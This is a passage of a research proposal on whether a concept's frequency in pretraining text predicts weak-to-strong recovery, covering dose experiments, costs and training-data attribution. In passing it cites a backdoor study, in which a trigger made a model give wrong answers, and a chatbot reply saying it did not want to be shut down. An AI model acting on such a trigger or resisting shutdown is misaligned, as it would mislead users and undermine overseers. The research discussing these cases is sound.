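The part of prevalence's effect on recovery that passes through salience is *a* × *b*, and *d* is the rest. If a tenfold increase in prevalence raises salience by 0.05, and each 0.05 increase in salience raises recovery by 0.06, then *a* × *b* is 0.06. If *d* is 0.04, the total effect is 0.10.

This interpretation requires the strong assumptions that nothing outside the equations affects both prevalence and recovery, and that nothing outside them affects both salience and recovery. Task difficulty is an obvious problem, since a hard task lowers both the probe's accuracy and the student's. Comparing corpora helps with the first assumption, and randomly assigning prevalence would satisfy it, but neither guarantees the second, because a model may represent a concept more clearly for reasons that also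 make it easier to finetune.

Prevalence can also improve the supervisor's labels, and tasks with better labels may have clearer representations. If they do, *b* would include some of the labels' effect. Using one fixed supervisor for every corpus solves this problem. The basic equations also assume that extra salience helps equally at every level of prevalence, which would be wrong if recovery jumps at a threshold.

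If the probe measures salience poorly, *b* will usually be too small and *d* too large, so salience will seem less important than it is. The mediation analysis also needs more data than the main test, because it has to detect both *a* and *b*. If a study has an 80% chance of detecting *a* and, independently, an 80% chance of detecting *b*, its chance of detecting both is 64%. With 40 tasks, the analysis can suggest an explanation but is unlikely to confirm it.

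### Interpreting the results

A positive slope that remains after controlling for difficulty would be the first direct evidence that prevalence predicts recovery. Its practical value would depend on how closely tasks follow the trend. If the slope is 0.10 per tenfold increase in occurrences and the standard deviation around the line is 0.20, going from 1,000 to 100,000 occurrences raises expected recovery by 0.20, but the prediction for any single task could still be off by about 0.40 in either direction. A developer could use the count to choose which tasks to check first, but couldn't rely on it to predict recovery on a particular task. An unmeasured confound could still produce the slope, so finding the same result in the comparison between corpora would make the evidence much more convincing.

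A slope near zero is informative only if its confidence interval is narrow. With 40 tasks, the same residual standard deviation of 0.20, a standard deviation of 1 in log prevalence and half of that variation explained by difficulty, the standard error of the slope is 0.20/√(40 × 0.5) = 0.045. An estimate of zero would then have an interval from about −0.09 to 0.09, which includes a slope of 0.05 per tenfold increase in prevalence. A slope that size would raise recovery by 0.15 between 100 and 100,000 occurrences. The study would need about 120 tasks to narrow the interval to ±0.05. Researchers should also look at the three scores separately, since prevalence may have raised all of them without changing recovery.

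**A slope that vanishes with controls** means different things depending on the control. If it vanishes when researchers control for difficulty, the original correlation probably came from common concepts being easier. If it vanishes only when they control for label quality, prevalence may still affect recovery by making the supervisor more accurate, and a developer could still use prevalence to predict recovery. In both cases, the size of the slope matters, not whether it is significant. If the estimate goes from 0.10 with a standard error of 0.03 to 0.09 with a standard error of 0.05, it is no longer significant but has hardly changed.

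**A slope for capability tasks only** would be the hardest result to interpret. Prevalence may matter less for safety concepts, perhaps because they compete with similar concepts that are also common, such as politeness. But safety concepts are also harder to count, and counting errors flatten a slope. Researchers could check for this by counting the capability concepts with the same kind of passage classifier they use for safety. If the capability slope remains with these cruder counts, measurement error is a less likely explanation.

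The difference may also be due to chance. With 20 tasks of each kind, the standard error of the difference between the two slopes is about twice that of the overall slope, or 0.09 in the example above. Slopes of 0.10 for capability and 0.02 for safety would differ by less than one standard error. Researchers should test the difference directly instead of noting that one slope is significant and the other isn't. If the difference is significant, developers should not use results from capability tasks to predict how well weak labels will teach honesty or harmlessness.

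## A test by training models on controlled concept frequencies

Researchers who pretrain their own models can randomly assign how much text about each concept goes into the corpus. This removes confounds such as task difficulty and popularity, even those that a study of existing corpora would fail to measure.

This test works best with invented concepts, because real ones already appear in ordinary web text. Suppose a gift is "tessary" if the giver made it and the recipient did not ask for it. After checking that the word is absent from the rest of the corpus, researchers know the model can learn it only from documents they insert. They can also prevent leakage by keeping the test questions out of those documents.

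Earlier studies have trained models on invented concepts, though not with weak labels. *LECAT* (2026) trained a model with 68 million parameters on simple stories mixed with text about two made-up categories, one of which was "pezzdens", which are fast. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) continued pretraining Pythia and OLMo 2 models on data in which 4 of every 32 sequences were about invented categories.

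### Assigning the doses

Researchers would invent 25 concepts and divide them at random into five sets of five. In each pretraining run, each set would receive a different dose, and the doses would rotate from run to run:

| Run | Set A | Set B | Set C | Set D | Set E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 0 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 100 |
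| 4 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

After five runs, every concept has had every dose once. Each concept can then be its own control:

recovery = concept constant + run constant + β log₁₀(1 + dose) + error

Some doses rise from one run to the next while others fall, so the five runs can determine β. Checkpoints of a single model could not, because all the counts rose together. The runs give 125 recovery scores, and log₁₀(1 + dose) has a standard deviation of 1.72. If the residual standard deviation is 0.20, the standard error of β is 0.20/(1.72 × √125), or about 0.01, compared with 0.045 in the search across 40 existing tasks.

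The dose counts only demonstrations, such as a story in which someone explains why a surprise hand-knitted scarf was tessary and a requested one was not. Each concept would also get enough documents that merely mention the word, for instance in the name of a street, to bring its total to 100,000. A concept with a dose of 0 would appear in as many documents as one with a dose of 100,000, so familiarity with the word couldn't explain a difference in recovery. Comparing the dose-0 concepts with five more that appear nowhere in the corpus would show whether mentions alone help.

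At 400 tokens per document, the inserted text comes to 1 billion tokens in every run, or 1% of a 100-billion-token corpus. The other 99% is identical across runs, so every model trains on the same amount of text. In contrast, Li and colleagues kept the amount of clean text constant when they added posts from an abusive forum. Their corpus therefore grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and the models that saw more toxic text also trained for longer.

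Putting 25 concepts in one run saves money, but the concepts may interfere with each other. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, checked for interference when they inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the same corpus. Models trained with only one of the three kinds of text memorised it about as well as the model trained with all three. Concepts could still interfere in a way that memorised passages don't, for example if training on some invented words makes others easier to learn. That would raise recovery at low doses and flatten the curve of recovery against frequency.

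The pretraining seed matters too. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) studied 278 small models that differed only in their pretraining seed. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), changing the seed moved average benchmark scores by less than half a point, but a model with a typical average could still represent a particular concept unusually well. Repeating all five runs with new seeds would be the best check.

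### Fixing the labels

In the first stage, the researchers would write the weak labels themselves and make exactly 75% of them correct, so that label quality would be the same for every concept at every dose.

The pattern of errors should vary separately. Suppose that, of 1,000 gifts, 500 are tessary, 250 are handmade but requested, and 250 are not handmade. The researchers could make three sets of labels:

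- Random errors: they flip a random quarter of the correct labels.
- Systematic errors: they call every handmade gift tessary, which is wrong for the 250 requested ones.
- Mixed errors: they mislabel 150 of the 250 handmade but requested gifts and 100 of the other 750.

Random errors favour the true rule and systematic errors favour the wrong one (here, "handmade"), as with the film reviews labelled by length. Pretraining could make the most difference with mixed errors, where "handmade" matches 800 labels and the true rule matches 750. A student that already knows what "tessary" means might prefer the true rule despite its slightly worse fit.

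The finetuning prompt should include the word "tessary", since otherwise the student may not connect the task with the pretraining text. The concepts should also be simple enough for the strong model to learn from correct labels even at a dose of 0. With the weak score fixed at 75% and the ceiling barely changing, any change in recovery then comes from the student. If the ceiling is 95%, a student that improves from 79% to 87% raises recovery from 0.2 to 0.6.

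The second stage would use real supervisors. Researchers would pretrain five small models, with perhaps 150 million parameters each, and rotate the doses among them in the same way. Pairing every small model with every large one gives 25 pairs. For each concept, these pairs cover every combination of supervisor dose and student dose exactly once. Pairs with equal doses match the usual situation, in which both models are trained on similar text. Researchers can use the other pairs to test whether prevalence affects recovery through the strong model's knowledge or through the supervisor's labels.

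### What each explanation predicts

These invented recovery scores show what the first stage might find with mixed errors:

| Explanation | Never mentioned | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations help gradually | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Demonstrations help past a threshold | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Mentions are enough | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
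| Prevalence has no effect | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If task difficulty or popularity produces the correlation in existing corpora, the experiment should give the flat line in the last row. The line should also be flat if prevalence works only by improving the supervisor's labels, but in that case recovery would change with the supervisor's dose in the second stage. Recovery could fall as that dose increases, because a better supervisor leaves a smaller gap.

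Research on invented facts gives some reason to expect a frequency threshold. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, resumed pretraining OLMo models and inserted passages about fictional people and places. In two of their conditions, each passage appeared ten times, once every 100 training steps, either word for word or paraphrased. Each appearance made the model more likely to complete statements about the passage correctly, but the improvement then faded. They suggest that a model never learns a fact if it forgets each appearance before the next one.

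Wei and colleagues pretrained on 100 billion tokens in 48,000 steps. In a run of that length, a dose of 100 documents works out to one about every 480 steps, and a dose of 1,000 to one every 48. If models learn concepts the way they learn the facts Chang and colleagues studied, the effect of 1,000 documents should accumulate, while 100 might have no lasting effect. Concepts may need less frequent exposure than facts, since different demonstrations all reinforce the same rule.

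Corpus size also matters. Wei and colleagues inserted the same passages the same number of times into corpora of 100 and 500 billion tokens, and the models trained on the larger corpus memorised the passages less well. If only the documents' share of the corpus matters, 1,000 documents in 100 billion tokens correspond to 40,000 in 4 trillion.

### The cost

Pretraining takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. A model with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens therefore needs

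6 × 10⁹ × 10¹¹ = 6 × 10²⁰ operations.

An H100, a chip widely used to train AI models, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% utilisation, one run would take about 417 hours on a single chip. Wei and colleagues' training time suggests that this estimate is realistic. Their smaller model, with 1.2 billion parameters, took 1,130 hours on A100 chips, which are about a third as fast.

Training the five large models and five small supervisors would take about 2,400 chip-hours, which would cost $7,200 if a chip rents for $3 an hour. The two stages need about 1,350 finetuning runs. With 5,000 examples of 200 tokens, each run takes around 15 seconds of computation, so all of them would take about six hours, plus time for loading and testing the models. The researchers would also have to generate about 5 million documents, or 2 billion tokens. *Alignment Pretraining* generated about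 11 billion tokens.

Continued pretraining would take much less time. Training an existing 1-billion-parameter model on 5 billion more tokens takes about 21 hours, and even a 7-billion-parameter model would take about 146 hours. The highest dose would have to fall to 10,000, because otherwise the inserted documents would make up a fifth of the text.

The main drawback is that the model has seen all the inserted text recently. Wei and colleagues trained models that saw the inserted passages only during one quarter of pretraining. The final model had not memorised the passages if they came in the first quarter, but it memorised more when they came in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout. *Alignment Pretraining* found a similar effect on behaviour. Adding documents in the last 1% of training changed the model's choices more than spreading about ten times as many over the whole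 run.

A study using continued pretraining could therefore exaggerate the effect of prevalence. To check, researchers could stop inserting documents, continue training on ordinary text, and measure recovery after another 1, 2 and 4 billion tokens. If the slope keeps shrinking, it depends at least partly on recency. Continued pretraining is a good way to test the documents and tasks before paying for the full experiment.

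### Experiments with real concepts

Li and colleagues came closest to measuring a dose-response curve for a safety concept. They trained 1-billion-parameter OLMo models with six levels of toxic text, from 0% to 25%, and two seeds at each level. The average accuracy of linear probes for toxicity rose by only about one percentage point from the lowest level to the highest, though it rose more in some parts of the model.

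They then trained the models to be less toxic, and how much the toxic pretraining text helped depended on the training method. After ordinary finetuning, the toxicity score was 39.3 for the model with no toxic pretraining text and 37.6 for the model with 10%. After preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two replies, the scores were 38.9 and 27.5. Weak-to-strong experiments mostly use ordinary finetuning, so they may show little of the effect that the prevalence hypothesis predicts. The curves also turned upwards again at 20% toxic text, so a straight-line fit could miss part of the effect.

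*Alignment Pretraining* examined how text about AI systems affects a model's own choices. The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. In two of the models, synthetic documents made up about 1% of the text. One set described AI systems that behaved well in high-stakes situations, and the other described AI systems that behaved badly in similar situations. The models then had to choose between a good and a bad action:

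| Pretraining text | Bad choices, situations covered by the documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

A count of documents about AI systems facing such choices would be nearly the same for the last two models, even though they behaved very differently. The content of documents about a concept can therefore matter much more than their number. But these scores measure what a model is inclined to do, and a model inclined to behave badly may still recognise good behaviour when asked.

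The later results fit that possibility. After standard safety training, the model pretrained on more text about bad behaviour made fewer bad choices than the one pretrained on ordinary text. Perhaps the extra text made the concept more salient and so easier to train against, as the prevalence hypothesis would predict. But the evidence is thin. Each pretraining run took about 20,000 H100 hours, so the researchers could not repeat any with another seed.

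Filtering a concept out of the pretraining text can show what happens when its frequency is near zero. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed the roughly 8% of pretraining documents that contained terms related to biological threats, then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the rest. The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed subject but about as well on unrelated ones. Finetuning on 300 million tokens about the subject did not make up for the missing knowledge, so a few thousand weak labels are unlikely to. Correct labels might not either, in which case the ceiling would fall along with the student's score and recovery could stay the same.

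Researchers can also select pretraining text by its effect. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo3-32B solved sums whose answers were 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a sum whose answer broke the pattern. The model's accuracy on the last sum was 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. The researchers then continued pretraining from one checkpoint with three different selections of text. With random text, the model kept switching between doing the sum and continuing the pattern. With text that had encouraged one of these behaviours in the original run, that behaviour became stable.

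This was a small experiment on a single toy test. The researchers chose the text by its effect on that test and didn't count how often any concept appeared. The experiment does show that the choice of pretraining text can control which of two rules a model follows. A student has to choose between two rules in the same way when a rival concept fits the weak labels. The swings also appeared after finetuning, so recovery measured at a single checkpoint in the dose experiment could be misleading. Researchers should average it over several neighbouring checkpoints.

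### Released models that researchers could test now

The Hubble models allow a randomised test without new pretraining. Wei and colleagues inserted biographies of fictional people into the pretraining text, randomly assigning each to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. A researcher could write true and false statements about these people, label 75% of them correctly, and finetune the 8-billion-parameter model on the statements about some of the people. Testing it on the others would show how recovery depends on the number of copies of a person's biography.

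Recovery would have no clear meaning for people with 0 copies, because even correct labels cannot teach a model the birthplace of someone who is absent from its pretraining text. The test only works if the ceiling exceeds 75%, which probably limits it to people with many copies. It also covers separate facts rather than a general concept, but it could be finished in days.

The *Alignment Pretraining* models are better for studying a safety concept. Researchers could finetune each of the four models in the table on the same weak labels to judge whether an AI system's action was acceptable. The test should use the situations that the synthetic documents did not cover. Researchers would also need to record each model's score before finetuning, because the one trained on good behaviour may already score higher than its supervisor.

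O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered and unfiltered models as well. Researchers could finetune both on identical weak labels for biology and for unrelated subjects. If prevalence matters, filtering should reduce recovery more on the biology questions closest to the removed text. Each of these two suites has too few models to show the shape of the curve relating frequency to recovery.

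### Objections

Invented concepts may not behave like honesty or harm. Honesty appears in novels, court reports and arguments between friends, and overlaps with many other concepts, such as politeness and accuracy, whereas "tessary" has one definition and one obvious rival. The experiment can still test the mechanism the hypothesis depends on. If 100,000 demonstrations don't help a student recover a simple concept, there is less reason to think that frequency explains recovery of a complicated one. A positive result would be harder to extend to honesty. The best follow-up would vary the amount of text that demonstrates a real safety concept, as Li and colleagues did for toxicity, and measure recovery at each level.

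A second worry is that small models, like those in DataDecide, may show little weak-to-strong gain. Researchers can reduce this risk by making the invented tasks much easier than existing ones and by using synthetic labels, which don't require an even smaller supervisor. Undertraining is also less of a concern at 100 billion tokens. In Yao and colleagues' study, Pythia students began to beat their supervisors after roughly 8 billion tokens, although the Pythia model was larger. Researchers could run a pilot with the highest dose and random label errors. If the student is no more accurate than its labels, they should move to a 7-billion-parameter model and use continued pretraining. Chang and colleagues found that a model of that size gained more from each inserted passage than one with 1 billion parameters.

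The most serious practical problem is that the inserted documents may be too uniform. Wei and colleagues inserted some test questions up to 256 times. Their models memorised the answers but mostly did no better on other questions from the same tests, and on one test they did worse. Even documents that were not copies caused trouble for O'Brien and colleagues, who had a language model rewrite biology papers with false information to make their filtered models even less knowledgeable. The models' scores often went up instead. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents, written one at a time, did not form a coherent set of beliefs and taught the models to exploit clues in the test.

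Researchers can reduce this problem by having several language models write the documents in many genres and lengths, all from one consistent description of each concept. *Alignment Pretraining* used six models and formats ranging from news articles to science fiction, and the effect of its documents about good behaviour carried over to situations they did not describe. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* found that varied synthetic text was more useful than consistently formatted text. People should write the final test questions so that a student can't succeed by recognising a language model's style.

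The experiment can also test whether the variety of demonstrations matters. At a dose of 10,000, some concepts could get 10,000 different demonstrations and others 100 demonstrations repeated 100 times each. If recovery is much higher for the first group, a corpus search should count distinct demonstrations instead of all copies.

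## Tracing recovery back to training documents

A corpus count shows that text about a concept was present, but not that it affected the model. Training-data attribution is meant to estimate whether it did. Suppose a corpus contains 50,000 film reviews with star ratings, and recovery is high on a task about judging reviews. The strong model may have learned to judge reviews from the ratings or from ordinary conversation about films. If it learned from conversation, removing every rated review would have little effect on recovery.

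### Influence functions

Most attribution methods build on the influence function, which estimates how much a chosen quantity would change if one document had slightly more weight in training. The quantity, *f*, can be anything that varies smoothly with the model's parameters, such as the log-probability of an answer. The formula is

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ is the list of the model's parameters, *z* is the document, and *L* is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the document's text. The gradients ∇L and ∇f list how fast *L* and *f* rise as each parameter increases. The formula has a minus sign because training moves the parameters in the direction opposite to ∇L. A document has positive influence if the changes that help the model predict it also raise *f*.

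The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the average loss over the whole corpus curves as the parameters change. The same push from one more document moves a parameter a long way where the curvature is low but barely moves it where the curvature is high, because a larger move would sharply raise the loss on the other documents. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, adjusts for this difference.

In a model with two parameters whose curvatures are 10 and 0.5, a document that pushes both with strength 1 moves the first by 0.1 and the second by 2. If *f* rises by 3 for each unit of the first and by 1 for each unit of the second, the influence is 3 × 0.1 + 1 × 2 = 2.3. Without the curvature term it would be 3 + 1 = 4, and most of it would come from the first parameter, which hardly moves. In a corpus of *N* documents, adding a second copy of this one would change *f* by about 2.3/*N*.

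For a model with 7 billion parameters, H has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store or invert. The formula also assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss, but developers of large models stop before then. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, worked around both problems for models with up to 52 billion parameters. They treated the layers as independent and approximated each layer's curvature using much smaller matrices, a method called EK-FAC. They also added a small constant to the curvature so that it can always be inverted. Their scores estimate how giving the document more weight would change the finished model if it stayed close to its current state. This is narrower than estimating what the model would have been like if the document had never been in the corpus.

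*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer et al., 2026) starts from the model's output instead. The method briefly trains the model towards and away from a piece of its own output, then checks which training documents the model predicts differently afterwards.

### The quantity to trace

The most informative test items are those where the weak supervisor is wrong and the student is right, because copying the labels can't explain them. For each one, researchers can take the student's log-odds for the correct answer over the weak label, and average them:

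f = average of ln[p(correct answer) / p(weak label)]

If the student gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 and the weak label 0.2, the log-odds are ln 4, or about 1.39. The correct answers should be split equally between "yes" and "no". Otherwise, a document that merely makes the student more likely to answer "yes" could look influential.

Many studies use the loss on the whole response instead, which can give a very different ranking. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, finetuned an 8-billion-parameter model on science questions after corrupting the answers in some examples and the explanations in others. They used influence scores to look for the corrupted examples. When *f* measured the model's preference for an answer, the rankings scored between 0.64 and 0.94 at finding corrupted answers, where 1 is perfect. When *f* was the loss on the explanation,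 they scored 0.11 to 0.13. The explanation loss worked better for finding corrupted explanations. Since weak-to-strong tasks mostly require a yes-or-no judgement, the log-odds are the natural choice for *f*.

A document's influence on the weakly supervised student alone doesn't measure its effect on recovery, because the same document may also raise the ceiling, sometimes by enough to lower recovery. Researchers should therefore trace both the student and the ceiling model, using the average probability of the correct answer over all test items as a smooth substitute for accuracy.

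### Two stages of training

Pretraining documents affect the student only through the base model, the pretrained model from which finetuning starts. The simplest approach is to give the base model the test questions and trace its answers back to pretraining documents. This shows which documents help the model answer without finetuning, but it may miss the documents most relevant to the prevalence hypothesis, which matter only once finetuning on the weak labels has shown the model which distinction to make.

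Tracing the finetuned student fits the hypothesis better, but it requires an assumption about how finetuning affects a change in the base model. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) took the gradient of *f* from finetuned models and everything else from their base models. In effect, they assumed that every change in the base model carries through finetuning unaltered. This assumption may be reasonable for ordinary instruction training, but it is doubtful for training on weak labels, which can push the student towards the supervisor's mistakes.

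Chen, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Stage Influence Function*, derived a score that covers both stages. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) adapts the idea to large language models by assuming that finetuning keeps the parameters close to their pretrained values. It represents this as a penalty on the distance between the two. If the penalty has strength λ and the finetuning loss has curvature *h* in some direction, the share of a pretraining change in that direction that survives finetuning is

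λ / (λ + h)

Only 10% of the change remains in a direction that the weak labels constrain strongly (*h* = 9λ), compared with 91% in one they barely constrain (*h* = 0.1λ). So pretraining documents should matter most where the weak labels do little to determine which rule the model learns.

Tracing is also harder in practice if finetuning replaces the model's next-word output with a yes-or-no classifier, because nobody can then calculate the student's loss on a pretraining document. It is easier to keep the original output and train the student to write "yes" or "no".

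### What attribution has found in large models

Grosse and colleagues found that the training passages that most influence a model's output have a more abstract connection to it in larger models. One output they studied was a chatbot's reply that it did not want to be shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages merely shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay. A search for phrases from the reply would probably have missed that scene.

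They also found that a passage had almost no influence when its key phrases came in the opposite order from those in the question and answer. If that holds generally, a star rating printed before a review teaches a model less about judging reviews than one printed after it, even though both add equally to a count of co-occurrences.

Ruis and colleagues' study is the most relevant to demonstrations. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions for each model. On most of the mathematical tasks, a document that influenced the answer to one question tended to influence answers to others that needed the same calculation with different numbers. This pattern was mostly absent for factual questions. With the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer for 55% of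 factual questions but only 7% of mathematical ones. The top documents for the mathematical questions often showed how to do the calculation. For all 20 questions about the slope of a line, the larger model's top 100 documents included code or mathematics for finding a slope.

We would expect this if models learn a general skill from demonstrations. But the influence was not more widely spread for mathematics than for facts. In the larger model, the influence for mathematics was slightly more concentrated, although Ruis and colleagues thought this might be noise. They also searched only a small sample of the corpus, so they may have missed rare documents with a large effect.

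Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched an entire corpus of 160 billion tokens for passages that influenced an 8-billion-parameter model's answers to 5,415 factual questions. A keyword search put at least one passage stating the fact in its top ten for 85% of the facts, compared with 52% for their attribution method, TrackStar. They then trained the finished model for one more step on each retrieved passage. The probability of the correct answer rose by an average of 2.11% with TrackStar's passages and 0.83% with the keyword search's. This test somewhat favours TrackStar, because its formula predicts the effect of a very similar training step, but the gap is large.

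Many of the influential passages helped the model make a good guess. For the fact that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a professor also named Alemayehu. The model may just have linked the name to Ethiopia. Counting statements or demonstrations would miss this kind of evidence.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds passages of an OLMo model's response that appear word for word in the training data. It searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds. Liu and colleagues warn against reading the matches as causes of the response. A student's one-word answer would match millions of documents that had nothing to do with it. Exact matching also misses real sources when the wording changes slightly. In tests on computer code, *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming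 variables made OLMoTrace ineffective on passages longer than 15 tokens.

### Accuracy when the right answer is known

Researchers studying large models can't check most of their rankings, because nobody knows which documents mattered. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They then looked at cases that only the model trained with those sentences got right. Their *f* compared a correct sentence with an incorrect one, much like the log-odds above. With the best method for each pattern, 30% to 86% of the top ten sentences contained it. For facts, at most 35% mentioned both terms.

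Some of the apparent errors may not be errors, because the models could often answer from other text. Removing the relevant sentences from Wikipedia lowered accuracy on facts only from 20.5% to 17.3%.

Attribution may work worst on common concepts, which is a more serious problem for the prevalence hypothesis. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) finetuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts and varied how many documents taught each one. EK-FAC ranked the right document first 70% of the time when each fact had one document, but when each had 50, only 45% of the right documents were in the top 50. For another method, TRAK, the share fell from about 90% to below 10%.

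Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the loss. Its gradient for each token is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that token. Once the model predicts the key word of a fact with 99% confidence, that word contributes almost nothing to the document's score, and the other tokens outweigh it in the document's average. Using log-odds for the training documents as well as the question removes the factor of 1 − *p*. Combined with scoring only each document's ten most influential tokens, this change raised one simple method's success rate from 1% to 100% on one of their datasets. These were finetuning experiments, and it is unknown whether the change works as well for pretraining.

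### What each explanation predicts

If prevalence explains recovery, many different documents that demonstrate the concept should each have a small positive influence, and their combined influence should be greater on tasks with high recovery. If contamination explains it, a few near copies of test items should account for most of the influence.

| | Prevalence | Contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Top documents | Varied demonstrations of the concept | Near copies of test items |
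| Influence of one document | Helps on many test items | Helps mainly on the item it copies |
| Effective number of documents | Large | Small |

The effective number of documents is (Σa)²/Σa², where *a* is each document's positive influence. A thousand documents with an influence of 0.001 each give 1,000. Three copies with 0.3 each and a hundred other documents with 0.001 each have the same total influence but an effective number of only 3.7.

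Random errors in the scores can also make influence look widely spread. Researchers should therefore compare demonstrations with documents of similar length and origin that don't show the concept. They should also keep the negative scores, because pages that repeat the myth about using 10% of the brain, for example, should lower the student's log-odds on that claim. Ruis and colleagues' results suggest that a document helping on many items is a better sign of a general concept than widely spread influence.

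Total influence is hard to compare between tasks because an influence function measures the effect of a small change in a training example's weight. Suppose recovery rises by β for each tenfold increase in demonstrations. With *n* demonstrations, one more adds about β/(*n* ln 10), so the influences of all *n* add up to about β/ln 10. If β is 0.10, the total is 0.043 whether the corpus contains 1,000 demonstrations or 100,000, even though recovery differs by 0.20 between the two. If the relationship levels off, the most common concepts will have the least total influence. Chang and colleagues may have seen this effect. For the most frequent facts, a smaller share of the influential passages stated the fact, perhaps because the model had learned those facts early and their final gradients were small.

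Adding up influence over many checkpoints would capture documents' effects on what the model learned early in training. A total calculated from the finished model alone could miss those effects, so a low one should not count against the hypothesis.

### Removing documents and retraining

The best check is to remove or down-weight the top-ranked documents, retrain, and measure recovery again. This has worked in finetuning. Ruis and colleagues finetuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples. Accuracy was 57% after they removed 2,000 examples at random and 38% after they removed the 2,000 most influential. Li and colleagues trained a model to give wrong answers when a trigger appeared in certain contexts, and it did so 81% of the time. Removing the top-ranked 10% of the training data cut this to about 5%, with little effect on other answers. *DATE-LM* (2025), a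 benchmark for attribution methods, uses a similar check with deliberately false facts.

Pretraining is much harder. Chang and colleagues' index of compressed gradients took up 87 terabytes, and they considered retraining too computationally intensive to attempt. Chance variation between runs also means that more runs are needed. To measure the effect of removing single examples, *LoRIF* (2026) trained one model on all the data and 50 models that were each missing one example, for each of 50 random seeds. That took 2,550 runs on a dataset of only 1,024 sequences.

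In a weak-to-strong test, researchers could remove groups of documents from a small pretraining corpus. They would need to pretrain at least four models: one on the full corpus, one without the top-ranked documents, one without an equal number of random documents, and one without an equal number of documents on the same subject that don't demonstrate the concept. They would replace the removed text with unrelated text to keep the amount of training constant. They would then finetune every model on the same weak labels and, separately, on correct labels, because removing the documents may also lower performance with correct labels.

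This test would detect contamination more easily than prevalence. If the student's answer depends on three copies of a test item, removing those three documents is enough to change it. But if a corpus has 10,000 demonstrations of a concept and the ranking finds 45% of them, as EK-FAC did with 50 documents per fact, removing those would leave 5,500. With β at 0.10, recovery would fall by only 0.026, far less than the chance variation between runs. To lower it by 0.20, researchers would have to remove 99% of the demonstrations.

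They could get closer by training a classifier on the top-ranked documents, then removing all text of the same kind. A drop in recovery would show that this kind of text had mattered, but not that adding more would help. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) similarly argues that the examples that influenced a model most are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next.

Attribution methods also need testing on a weak-to-strong student before researchers rely on them. The models from the dose experiment would suit this test well because researchers would know which documents demonstrated "tessary" and which only mentioned it as a street name. If a method couldn't rank the first group above the second, there would be little reason to trust its rankings for honesty or harm.
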